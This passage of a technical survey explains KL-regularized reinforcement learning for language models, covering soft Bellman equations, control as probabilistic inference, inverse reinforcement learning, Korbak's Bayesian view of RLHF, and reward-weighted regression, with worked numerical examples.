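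The policy also accounts for future entropy. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with the older method of randomizing each action separately, which does not steer the agent towards states where many good options remain.

### From a uniform reference to an informative one

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. If u gives each of n actions a probability of 1/n, then

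β H(p) = β log n − β KL(p, u).

The term β log n doesn't change which policy is best as long as every state offers n actions and every episode has the same length. When lengths vary, the entropy version adds β log n for each extra step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this adds about 10.8β per token, which creates a considerable incentive to write long replies.

With an informative reference q, the equations become

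V(s) = β log Σ q(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β),  p(a|s) = q(a|s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ).

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that assuming a uniform reference loses no generality, because one can add the logarithm of any other reference to the reward. For text, though, this requires a reward that carries much more information. If only one token is right and the reference is uniform over 50,000 tokens, the right token needs an advantage of 15.4β over every other to reach a probability of 99%. The reward would have to encode spelling, grammar and facts at every step. A pretrained reference already contains much of this information, so the reward only has to specify what should change.

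Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) used such a reference in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained neural networks on melodies and on text descriptions of molecules, then improved them with rewards for following rules of music theory or for drug-like properties, while penalizing divergence from the original network. They also tried adding log q to the reward without an entropy term. The best policy for that objective always produces the same sequence. The variety in the tilted distribution comes from the −log p term in the KL divergence, which this objective lacks.

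### Three learning algorithms

Solving the soft equations exactly requires a table of states and a model of the world. Several algorithms instead adapt Q-learning to learn approximate solutions from experience. They differ most in their choice of reference.

Haarnoja and colleagues' soft Q-learning uses a uniform reference policy. It is designed for continuous actions, where the sum over actions becomes an integral and sampling from the policy is difficult, so they trained a second network to produce approximate samples. They valued entropy itself, because a robot that has learned many ways of moving forward can explore more widely, recover from disturbances and learn a specific gait faster than one that knows a single way. Their simulations with swimming and walking robots confirmed the benefits for exploration and later learning.

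*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) introduced G-learning for a different purpose, to reduce a bias in Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum of noisy value estimates, which is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate averages 0.5. G-learning therefore penalizes divergence from a fixed prior policy, strongly at first and then less as experience accumulates. Fox and colleagues used a uniform prior in their experiments, but they recommend one that contains everything the designer knows "but nothing more", since a wrong prior can slow learning. For example, a prior can discourage walking into walls without forbidding it.

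In Ψ-learning, by Rawlik and colleagues, the reference is the policy from the previous round, so each round tilts the policy a little further towards high reward. In a one-step problem, k rounds at temperature β give the same policy as a single round at β/k. For the three replies A, B and C from the opening example, four rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of C to 0.962, as does one round at β = 0.25. Repeating the process moves all the probability to the best reply. Rawlik and colleagues proved that the expected cost never rises from one round to the next when each round solves its problem exactly, but in 2010 they could only conjecture that the policy converges to the best one.

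| Method | Reference | Purpose of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | Uniform | Explore and keep several solutions |
| G-learning | Fixed prior, uniform in the experiments | Avoid trusting noisy estimates early on |
| Ψ-learning | Policy from the previous round | Improve in small steps |
| Sequence Tutor | Pretrained network | Keep what the network learned from data |

In G-learning and Ψ-learning, the penalty is a temporary aid, and the goal is still the policy with the highest reward. In soft Q-learning and Sequence Tutor, the reference shapes the final policy, as it does in the standard RLHF objective.

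### Reading a reward from a policy

The soft equations can also be solved for the reward. When each action leads to a single next state s′, taking the logarithm of the policy equation gives

r(s, a) = β log p(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) call this property consistency in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*. Summing it over the steps of a path cancels the intermediate soft values, so the total reward equals β times the log-probability of the path's actions, plus the soft value at the start minus the soft value at the end. With a reference model q, log(p/q) replaces log p.

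In the earlier two-token example, the best policy raises the probability of a first B from 0.2 to 0.363 and of a second B from 0.2 to 0.649. The logarithms of the new probabilities divided by the old ones are 0.595 and 1.177. The soft value is 0.228 at the start, 0.823 after the first B, and 0 at the end if the reward is assigned to the second token. The first token's reward is therefore 0.595 + 0.228 − 0.823 = 0, and the second's is 1.177 + 0.823 − 0 = 2, matching the example.

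The equation holds for every path, including paths that the best policy rarely takes. Ordinary Q-learning lacks this property over several steps, because little can be learned about the value of the best action from the rewards that follow a poor one. Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse, that a policy and a value function are optimal if they satisfy the equation for every state and action. Their algorithm, path consistency learning, reduces the squared difference between the two sides on any data, whether or not the current policy produced it. It outperformed strong existing methods on several benchmarks. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes soft Q-learning as the one-step case. It also describes a later version, Trust-PCL, which replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty.

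The policy alone does not determine the reward of each step, because V is unknown. Any choice of V that is zero at the end gives rewards for which the same policy is optimal. If we set the soft value after the first B to 0 instead of 0.823, the two tokens have rewards of 0.823 and 1.177, which still add up to 2. Moving reward between steps like this is called potential shaping. If the starting value is also unknown, the total is known only up to a constant for each starting state. The policy still determines the differences in total reward between complete replies to the same prompt, and DPO uses these differences.

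The scale of the reward is also unknown, because behaviour depends only on r/β. Someone with strong preferences and poor control therefore looks the same as someone with weak preferences and good control. Researchers usually fix β = 1, which amounts to assuming they know how noisy the demonstrator is.

### Are mistakes random noise?

Identification is the econometricians' term for whether data can distinguish a model from its rivals, and Rawat (2026) calls it their "defining challenge" in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, much of the identification comes from the assumption about how people make mistakes. A zero reward no longer explains every behaviour, because it predicts that people act at random. If a driver takes the faster of two roads 73% of the time, the model infers a reward gap of about β. That number is meaningful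 only if the other 27% of trips fit the assumption, known as logistic noise or noisy rationality, that the odds of a mistake depend only on how much reward it loses.

Human error often has causes other than noise, such as false beliefs. If a driver keeps using a congested bridge because they have never heard of a new tunnel, the model will wrongly infer that they prefer the bridge. More data from the same driver will only make this wrong estimate more precise. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) addresses false beliefs by first estimating how a person thinks the world responds to actions, then inferring what the person wants. The method needs some tasks whose rewards are already known. It also keeps the soft Bellman equations, so it still treats any errors that false beliefs don't explain as noise.

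The way the model counts alternatives is also questionable. If the two routes that share a road differ by only one block, few drivers would treat them as separate options, yet the model still assigns them two thirds of the traffic.

Defenders reply that the model is a convenient minimal assumption. Gleave and Toyer note that it gives every demonstration some probability, so an occasional blunder doesn't rule out the true reward, and that related methods have scaled to complex simulated robots. Bayesian alternatives, which keep a distribution over possible rewards, have mostly been limited to small problems. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on people being noisily rational. They measure loss as the average negative log-probability of the actions taken, and show that their method has the smallest worst-case loss of any way of predicting actions, where the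 worst case is taken over every behaviour with the observed average features.

The causal-entropy method was tested on a simulated helicopter, using five flawed demonstrations of hovering. A competing method, which looks for a cost that makes the demonstrations optimal, did badly because no such cost existed. The causal-entropy method learned a cost whose optimal controller hovered better than the demonstrator. However, the flaws came from random noise added to an optimal controller's actions, so the experiment is not evidence about human error.

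The worst-case guarantee applies to predicting behaviour, not to discovering what people want. A model that wrongly infers that the driver loves bridges may still predict the driver's route to work very well, but a planner that maximizes the same reward in another city will take detours to cross bridges. The objection is therefore strongest when someone optimizes the inferred reward in new situations, as in RLHF.

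RLHF makes the same assumption about its raters. With two options and β = 1, the soft policy is the Bradley-Terry model. Gleave and Toyer point out that comparisons can cover situations that no demonstration reached, but require more mental effort from the person. A rater who consistently mistakes a confident tone for accuracy still produces the same data as one who values confidence for its own sake.

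## Control treated as probabilistic inference

Control as inference assumes that things went well and infers which actions probably led there. This makes planning an application of Bayes' rule, which turns a prior distribution (probabilities before some piece of evidence) into a posterior distribution (probabilities after it). Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers what people want from what they do.

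*Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats an agent's actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities. Planning then means computing the posterior over actions, given that the agent reaches its goal within a fixed number of steps.

*Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDP's* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) recasts maximizing expected reward as maximizing a likelihood. This requires turning rewards, which come in degrees, into probabilities of an event that either happens or doesn't, such as reaching a goal. In a one-step problem, rewards can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each action can be treated as succeeding with a probability equal to its reward. A policy's probability of success then equals its expected scaled reward, so the same policy maximizes both.

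In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) showed that computing the best controls for Todorov's problems, where the control cost is already a KL divergence, is an inference calculation. They used approximate inference to handle versions of a block-stacking task and a cooperative game that were too complex to solve exactly. Rawlik and colleagues recast control problems with arbitrary dynamics and costs as approximate inference. Levine's 2018 tutorial, which became the usual reference, put this work into a common form and presented the underlying idea as an old one.

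### The optimality variable

Levine attaches to each step a yes-or-no variable O, the optimality variable, which equals 1 when the step counts as optimal. Its probability is the exponential of the reward. For a single reply y, with the temperature included,

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from every reward meets this condition without changing the solution.

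Now use the reference model q as the prior over replies and condition on O = 1. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | O = 1) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,  with  Z = P(O = 1).

The posterior is the tilted distribution, and the partition function is the probability that a reply from the reference model succeeds. In the earlier two-token example, subtracting 2 from each reward gives BB a success probability of 1 and every other reply a success probability of e⁻² = 0.135. A reply from the reference model therefore succeeds with probability 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.135 = 0.17. BB makes up 0.04/0.17 = 0.235 of those successes, and this fraction is its probability under the optimal policy.

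Todorov's desirability can also be interpreted, up to a constant, as the probability that every step from a given state onward will be optimal. Levine computes these probabilities backwards from the last step, and their logarithms are the soft values.

Z is still a sum over all replies. Variational inference avoids computing it by choosing a distribution p from a manageable family and making it as close as possible to the posterior t. Dividing the earlier identity J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p, t) by β, and writing P(O = 1) for Z, gives

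log P(O = 1) = J(p)/β + KL(p, t).

Since the KL divergence is never negative,

log P(O = 1) ≥ J(p)/β = (average of r(y) under p)/β − KL(p, q).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, where "evidence" means the event O = 1. Maximizing a KL-penalized reward is therefore variational inference.

### Conditioning on good luck

When outcomes are random, exact inference can lead to poor choices. Suppose an assistant can either ask what a user meant, which always gives a reward of 1, or guess, which gives 2 or −2 with equal probability. The prior gives each action a probability of one half, and β = 1.

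Asking has a weight of e¹ = 2.718, and guessing has a weight of ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.762. Given success, the posterior probability of guessing is 3.762/(2.718 + 3.762), or 58%, although guessing has an average reward of 0 and asking has a reward of 1.

The problem is that the evidence changes the probabilities of everything uncertain, including the user's intention. Guesses are right half the time, but among successful guesses, 7.389/(7.389 + 0.135), or 98%, are right. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can influence the world's randomness, at a penalty. The approximation in Ziebart's model favoured the ferry over the bridge for the same reason.

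Levine corrects this by letting p change only the actions and fixing the outcomes at their true probabilities. Those probabilities then appear in both p and the prior, so they cancel in the logarithm. This leaves the average reward over real outcomes minus β times the KL divergence between the policies. The weights become e¹ for asking and e⁰ = 1 for guessing, so the assistant guesses 27% of the time.

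| | Probability of guessing | Average reward the calculation assumes | Average reward in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 58% | 1.54 | 0.42 |
| Variational solution with fixed outcomes | 27% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) obtains both solutions from one objective, which has separate KL penalties for changing the policy and for changing the world's transitions. When the two penalties have equal weight, the result is exact inference. As the weight on the transition penalty grows without limit, the result approaches the variational solution. Reversing the sign of the transition penalty makes the controller plan for unfavorable transitions, and in the example it would then guess only 9% of the time.

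Giving changes to the policy and changes to the dynamics the same KL weight makes inference optimistic about chance outcomes, but it also makes the Bellman equation linear and lets solutions be combined, as in linearly solvable control.

The gap widens if each round's policy becomes the next round's prior. After ten rounds, exact inference raises the probability of guessing to 96%, while the variational calculation reduces it to almost nothing. Bhole and colleagues report that Rawlik's later work proved what was a conjecture in 2010, that the variational sequence converges to the ordinary optimal policy. The exact-inference sequence converges to a risk-seeking policy.

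*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) avoids optimality variables by inferring a whole policy. It weights each deterministic policy by the exponential of its expected reward, so random outcomes are averaged before the exponential is applied. This agrees with the variational solution in a one-step problem but can differ over several steps. In Tolpin's example, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and another earns nothing and may lead back to the same choice. His posterior gives the ending action a probability of 73%, whatever the chance of returning. With an entropy bonus and a 90% chance of returning, the probability is only 22%, because each extra round earns more entropy.

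### Tools and conversations

Text that a model writes without interruption involves no luck of this kind, so exact inference and the variational solution agree if the reward is also fixed. Tolpin shows that a random reward is enough to make them differ. Given a choice between a certain 0.5 and a coin flip for 0 or 1, exact inference with β = 1 gives the coin flip a probability of 53%, while the variational solution gives each option 50%. An inconsistent grader or an unreliable software test could cause the same difference for a language model.

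Agents that search the web, run programs or talk with people often face random outcomes. Whether the optimism returns depends on how they are trained. PPO samples real outcomes and averages their rewards, so bad outcomes are weighted by how often they occur. As long as the KL penalty covers only the tokens that the model wrote, PPO is optimizing the variational objective.

The optimism returns if developers select transcripts by their success and train the model to imitate them, because this selection keeps lucky guesses and drops unlucky ones. Imitation minimizes the forward KL, and Bhole and colleagues cite a proof that minimizing it recovers the policy obtained by conditioning on optimality. If developers weight transcripts by exp(reward), a model that perfectly imitated the assistant in them would guess 58% of the time. The size of the bias in real agents depends on how much of their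 success is luck, which this calculation doesn't measure.

### Korbak's case against the reinforcement-learning frame

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies the framework to RLHF and concludes that reinforcement learning is not an adequate way to think about fine-tuning language models.

"RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference" begins with distribution collapse, in which a model trained only to maximize reward collapses onto the best-scoring replies. Better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent this, because it is the correct solution to the problem of maximizing reward. The KL penalty changes the target to a posterior, which keeps much of the reference model's variety.

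They argue against the reinforcement-learning frame for two reasons. Maximizing reward without the KL term leads to degenerate text, and a method called generative distributional control gets comparable results without reinforcement learning, by minimizing the forward KL. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, and that reward maximization is incidental.

This inference is too strong. Maximizing J(p) and minimizing KL(p, t) have the same gradients and the same solution, so no experiment with this objective could support one description over the other. Generative distributional control does show that other algorithms can approach such a target. But the target still has to specify which replies are better, and in RLHF that information comes from the reward.

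The Bayesian view is useful because it separates modelling (choosing the target distribution) from inference (approximating it). A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear can give every reply with a swear word a probability of zero and rescale the rest. No finite reward produces exactly that target. If a model turns out badly, the separation also helps the developer ask whether the target was wrong or the training failed to reach it.

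Whether collapse is undesirable depends on the task. Suppose a reference model answers an arithmetic question correctly 60% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 1, the posterior still gives wrong answers about 20% of the time, and this variety is not useful. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that for translation or summarization one might want only the best output, but they argue that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The second argument is about the most probable output, which need not be the one with the highest reward.

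Variety matters to someone who asks ten times for a cat's name. A reward can account for this only if it scores the ten replies together rather than separately. The KL penalty is a cruder way to encourage variety, because it preserves whatever variety the reference model has, useful or not.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given, even though it is an imperfect proxy that a policy can exploit and it depends on who the raters are. In two of the studies they cite, raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. They also say that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on training settings and does not yet explain why average reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

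The tilted distribution gives that relation in a simple case. If the rewards of the reference model's replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β and produces a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2 KL). This would explain the finding if a training run passed through a series of tilted distributions with falling β, but a run is not guaranteed to do so.

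### Is the exponentiated reward evidence?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, a likelihood is the probability of something observed, such as a positive medical test. In control as inference, the modeller does not observe the optimality variable but stipulates that it equals 1, and also chooses the exponential form of its likelihood. Levine grants that this form may at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" but defends it because it produces a natural posterior.

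The Bradley-Terry model allows a more literal reading. Suppose the evidence is that a rater preferred reply y to a rival with reward r₀. The likelihood is then

1 / (1 + exp(r₀ − r(y))).

This is nearly proportional to exp(r(y)) only when r₀ is much higher than the reward of any reply the model can produce. In the opening example with replies A, B and C, conditioning on the reply beating a rival with a reward of 2 gives C a posterior probability of 27%. If the rival's reward is 10, C's probability rises to 37%, the same as in the tilted distribution at β = 1.

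On this reading, β measures the amount of evidence. Winning k independent comparisons raises the likelihood of a single win to the kth power, which has the same effect as setting β = 1/k. Training with β = 0.1 therefore treats each reply as if ten raters had preferred it to a nearly unbeatable rival. These ten comparisons are hypothetical. The actual comparisons were used to estimate r, and a Bayesian treatment of them would also track the uncertainty in that estimate.

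The prior has a similar weakness. A pretrained model's probabilities describe which text is likely to follow a prompt, not a belief about which reply is best. The calculation follows Bayes' rule, but its inputs are design choices, and the rule does not determine which β to use.

### Luck and ignorance

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the framework leaves out a learning agent's uncertainty about its environment, which is the uncertainty the agent most needs to consider.

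Their simplest example has one action that earns 1, another that earns either 2 every time or −2 every time, and many others that earn slightly less than 1. The rewards resemble those of the assistant that asks or guesses, but here chance fixes the uncertain action's value only once. Trying that action once reveals its value and earns at most 3 less than the safe action would. If the value is 2, the agent gains an extra 1 in every later round.

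Algorithms such as soft Q-learning use only the current average estimate, which is 0 for the unknown action if both values are equally likely. With ten actions, they would try it about 4% of the time at β = 1 and about once in 200,000 rounds at β = 0.1.

O'Donoghue and colleagues propose K-learning, which averages the exponential over the agent's beliefs about each action's value. The unknown action's weight becomes ½e² + ½e⁻², the same 3.762 that misled the assistant. The optimism is sensible here because the agent learns from trying the action. With ten actions, K-learning would choose the unknown one 13% of the time at β = 1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. In larger problems, K-learning uses a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience with an action.

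*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* compares algorithms by regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. In its simple example, the lowest possible average regret is 1.5, and K-learning's is at most 2.2. Soft Q-learning's regret grows with the number of actions. The paper also notes that algorithms based on the standard framework work extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck.

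*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) replaces the stipulated optimality variable with a real unknown, whether the best policy for the true environment would visit a given state and take a given action there. The agent's beliefs about the environment determine the posterior probability of this event.

Their example is a chain of states with a reward of either 1 or −1 at the far end. Each step towards the end carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can exit at any state without penalty. Soft Q-learning exits with probability one half at each state, so it needs about a million episodes to reach the end of a 20-step chain. Under the new definition, an agent that has taken one step should keep going, because the first step could be optimal only if the reward at the end is 1. This agent reaches the end in two episodes on average.

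Computing these probabilities is usually intractable, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR. It gives each state and action its own bonus and temperature, which both shrink as uncertainty falls. They prove a regret bound close to the best for known methods of this kind. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version reached a standard agent's peak performance with about half as much experience.

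Standard RLHF, by contrast, uses the same temperature for well-understood and unfamiliar replies. Copying VAPOR's optimism would not be the right remedy, because trying an unusual reply is informative only if somebody then judges it. A frozen reward model's estimates do not improve when the policy tries new replies, so optimism would push the policy towards the replies that the reward model scores least reliably.

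### Sampling from the posterior

Training a new policy is only one way to approximate a target posterior. Korbak and colleagues point out that methods that filter or steer a model's output correspond to sampling algorithms in statistics.

Rejection sampling conditions on the optimality variable by sampling it. The method shifts all rewards so that the highest is zero, draws a reply y from the reference model, and keeps it with probability exp(r(y)/β). If it rejects the reply, it draws another. The accepted replies follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the two-token example, the acceptance probability is 0.17, so each accepted reply takes about six attempts. When acceptance is rare, the method needs too many attempts to be practical.

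Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the waste by intervening before a reply is finished. It runs many attempts in parallel and from time to time drops unpromising ones and copies promising ones. The ideal weights for this step come from the soft value, which must be estimated.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents built on models whose parameters cannot be changed. Earlier samplers for text needed the model's token probabilities, but this method needs only its outputs. It trains a small separate network to estimate future reward and uses the estimates to choose which of 15 attempts to continue. In a simulated online shop, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.11 with one attempt, 0.40 with the best of 15 complete attempts and 0.49 with the new method. In a crafting game, the stronger GPT-5.1 scored lower with the new method (0.79) than with the best of 15 (0.89). Hwang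 and colleagues suspect that the method discarded some promising attempts.

Hwang and colleagues score the best of 15 attempts, so their experiments test the method more as a search procedure than as a way to sample from the posterior. They also include the environment's transitions in the prior, so their target favours lucky outcomes as well as good actions. Their network reduces this bias because they train it on ordinary future reward, without the exponential. It would give the assistant's guess a value of 0, whereas the soft value is 1.3. However, keeping only the best attempt selects for luck again.

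This is harmless in a simulator because the agent can discard its unlucky attempts, but an agent cannot discard an attempt in which it has already sent an email or spent a customer's money.

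## Reward-weighted regression and matching a target distribution

Rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo leave the model unchanged, so they have to repeat their work for every prompt. A developer can instead do the sampling during training and teach the policy to produce the selected replies directly. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Draw samples from the reference model q.
2. Give each sample y the weight exp(r(y)/β).
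3. Train the policy to imitate the samples, counting each one in proportion to its weight.

Roboticists called this reward-weighted regression. Its attraction is that step 3 is ordinary supervised learning, which is usually more stable than reinforcement learning.

In the opening example, replies A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A thousand samples will contain about 700 As, 200 Bs and 100 Cs. At β = 1, each A counts once, each B 2.718 times and each C 7.389 times, so the weighted totals are about 700, 544 and 739. A policy that fits these weighted samples perfectly gives the replies probabilities of 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373, which is the tilted distribution t.

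In general, step 3 maximizes the average of exp(r(y)/β) log p(y) over samples from q. Since q(y) exp(r(y)/β) equals Z t(y), that average is

Z Σ t(y) log p(y) = −Z [ KL(t, p) + H(t) ],

where H(t) is the entropy of the target. The policy affects only the KL term, so weighted imitation minimizes the forward KL, KL(t, p). KL-penalized reinforcement learning, by contrast, minimizes the reverse KL. For a single prompt, Z is just a constant factor, and nobody needs to compute it.

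With many prompts, Z matters again, because each prompt has its own Z and training weights the prompt in proportion to it. Suppose the replies to one prompt have rewards of 9 or 10, and the replies to another have rewards of 0 or 1. At β = 1, the first prompt gets about 8,100 times as much weight, although the choice between its replies is no more important. A policy that could fit each prompt separately would still reach both targets, but a neural network shares its parameters between prompts, so training will mostly fit the first prompt.

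### From payoffs to advantages

Hinton proposed an early version of this method, the relative payoff procedure, in 1989. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, related it to expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model. They used the connection to find conditions under which every round raises the average reward, even if the parameters change a lot. In the simplest case, the weights are the rewards and the policy can take any form. One round then raises the average reward by the variance of the reward divided by its mean. If two actions with rewards of 1 and 2 start out equally likely, their new probabilities are one third and two thirds, and the average reward rises from 1.5 to 1.67.

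Weights must be positive, so rewards that are costs with no upper limit cannot be used as weights directly. Peters and Schaal (2007) faced this problem with robot arms in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. Many combinations of motor commands move the hand along the same path, and they wanted the one that took the least effort. They passed the cost through an exponential because they needed positive weights, not because of a KL penalty.

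Peters and Schaal also adapted the temperature during training. Their rule sets β to the weighted average cost of the latest samples, so the weights become more selective as the movements improve. In a small test problem, this made learning four times as fast as with a fixed temperature. The first data came from "motor babbling", random movements under a simple controller. After about two hours of practice, a simulated three-joint arm used almost exactly the optimal commands. A simulated seven-joint arm tracked its path about as accurately after six hours, but its commands were further from the optimum.

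*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) made the KL divergence explicit. Peters et al. worried that a learner choosing a policy purely by observed reward would abandon any state in which it happened to have tried only bad actions. Their method maximizes reward while keeping the new policy's states and actions within a KL divergence of ε from the observed data. The solution is again a tilted distribution, with weights exp(δ/η), where δ measures how much better an action turned out than the value of the state in which it was taken. The algorithm computes the temperature η from ε.

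Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, split each round into two steps. The first reweights the current policy's actions, with weights that grow exponentially with a learned Q-value, and the second fits a neural network to the result. The Q-value estimates an action's average future reward, so the algorithm can compare many actions in a state without trying them on the robot. Because the algorithm averages rewards before applying the exponential, it also avoids exact inference's bias towards risky actions that occasionally earn high rewards. A second KL limit stops the network from overfitting the samples. On simulated bodies, including a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom, the method often learned ten times as fast as the best existing methods.

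*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) returned to the simplicity of the 2007 method and corrected its uneven treatment of different states. It first trains a network to predict the average future reward from each state. It then imitates past actions with weights exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is the reward obtained minus the predicted reward. In the two-prompt example, if the two replies are equally common, this subtraction turns both pairs of rewards into −0.5 and 0.5, so the prompts count equally. On a simulated four-legged walker, the method scored 5,067, compared with 181 for reward-weighted regression. It also reuses stored experience, so the gap can't be attributed to the subtraction alone.

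### When the policy cannot match the target

If the policy can match t exactly, both directions of the KL divergence have the same optimum. They differ when it can't. Suppose t gives "Hello, sir" and "Bonjour, monsieur" a probability of 0.49 each, and the two mixed greetings share the remaining 0.02. Suppose also that the policy has to choose the second word without knowing the first.

| Greeting | Target | Best fit by forward KL | Best fit by reverse KL |
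|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, sir | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| Bonjour, monsieur | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Either mixture | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.047 |

The forward KL heavily penalizes a policy that rarely produces something common in the target, so the best fit covers both languages, and half of its greetings are mixtures. The reverse KL heavily penalizes a policy that often produces something rare in the target, so the best fit almost drops French. An equally good fit keeps French and almost drops the other language. Weighted imitation can therefore lead to poor replies, while KL-penalized reinforcement learning can reduce variety.

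A real language model conditions its second word on the first, so its errors will be smaller and harder to predict. The direction of the KL can still matter in practice. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, found that an earlier robot-learning method by Wang and colleagues used the forward KL in the paper but the reverse KL in the public code. Serra-Gomez and colleagues report notable differences in performance between the two.

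### Fixed and moving references

The reference model does not appear in the formula for the weights in step 2 and enters only as the source of the samples. If the newly trained policy produces the next batch of samples, it becomes the new reference, which changes the objective even if nobody intended it. Peters and Schaal's method works this way, as do the repeated version of relative entropy policy search and the method of Abdolmaleki and colleagues. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, the samples come from a mixture of recent policies, so the reference changes more slowly.

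As with Ψ-learning, k rounds at temperature β with resets give the same policy as a single round at β/k. The table shows replies A, B and C over four rounds at β = 1.

| Round | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from previous round | KL from original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.40 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.62 | 0.275 | 1.213 |
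| 3 | 0.016 | 0.089 | 0.895 | 1.88 | 0.105 | 1.831 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.962 | 1.96 | 0.033 | 2.105 |

The last row is the solution for β = 0.25 from the opening example. With a fixed reference at β = 1, training would stop at the first row after the start, however long it ran. With resets, the policy keeps moving towards always giving reply C, as it would with no penalty. The divergences between successive rounds add up to 0.75 nats, but the final policy is 2.1 nats from the original. A developer who monitored only the penalty in each round would greatly underestimate the total change.

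A moving reference controls the size of each step, and small steps help because the samples are limited. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's replies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.25, the target's average reward is 4 higher than the reference model's, but the best of 1,000 samples is typically only about 3.2 higher, so there are usually no replies at the target's level to imitate. At β = 1, the target's average is only 1 higher, and about 16% of the samples exceed it. Four rounds at β = 1, each with fresh samples from the updated reference, reach the β = 0.25 target.

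To keep the original reference q while sampling from a newer policy p, one has to correct the weights to q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / p(y). After the first round in the table, the corrected weight is 1.983 for all three replies, so further training doesn't change the policy. Without the correction, the weights are still 1, 2.718 and 7.389, and the policy keeps changing.

A fixed penalty was supposed to keep the policy from forgetting its starting point, and resetting the reference removes that protection. Forgetting does no harm to a robot that began with random movements, but a language model's starting point contains most of what it has learned about language, and a reward model measures only some of that.

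Serra-Gomez and colleagues also use a moving reference, but theirs is a source of better actions as well as a limit on change. A planner simulates many sequences of actions, weights them by exponentiated reward, and proposes what the robot should do. The learned policy maximizes reward with a KL penalty towards the planner's proposals, and its own suggestions in turn improve the planner. Intermediate penalties worked better than ignoring the planner or copying it.

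### Text with a correct answer

In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016), Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues applied exponential weights to speech recognition and machine translation. Ordinary training shows the model one correct output and treats every other output as equally wrong. Their method also trains on imperfect outputs, with probabilities proportional to exp(−d/β), where d is the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an output into the correct one.

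This is a tilted distribution with a uniform reference, and it has the same optimum as maximizing reward with an entropy bonus. Training minimizes the forward KL. Norouzi and colleagues can sample from the target directly because they can estimate how many sentences lie at each distance. They pick a distance and then a random sentence at that distance. The model therefore never generates text during training, and they can start from a randomly initialized network. Reinforcement learning for such tasks had always started from a network trained in the ordinary way.

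The uniform reference makes the method very sensitive to temperature. For a ten-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the paper's formula gives 630,000 sentences at a distance of 1. At β = 1, their combined probability is about 230,000 times that of the correct sentence, and the two probabilities are equal only at β ≈ 0.075. The method still improved on ordinary training in both tasks, and it worked best when the targets were so spread out that the original sentence rarely appeared in training.

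A request for advice or a poem has no single correct answer from which to measure a distance. So for open-ended text, a language model has to generate the samples, and something else has to judge them.

### Keeping the replies that pass

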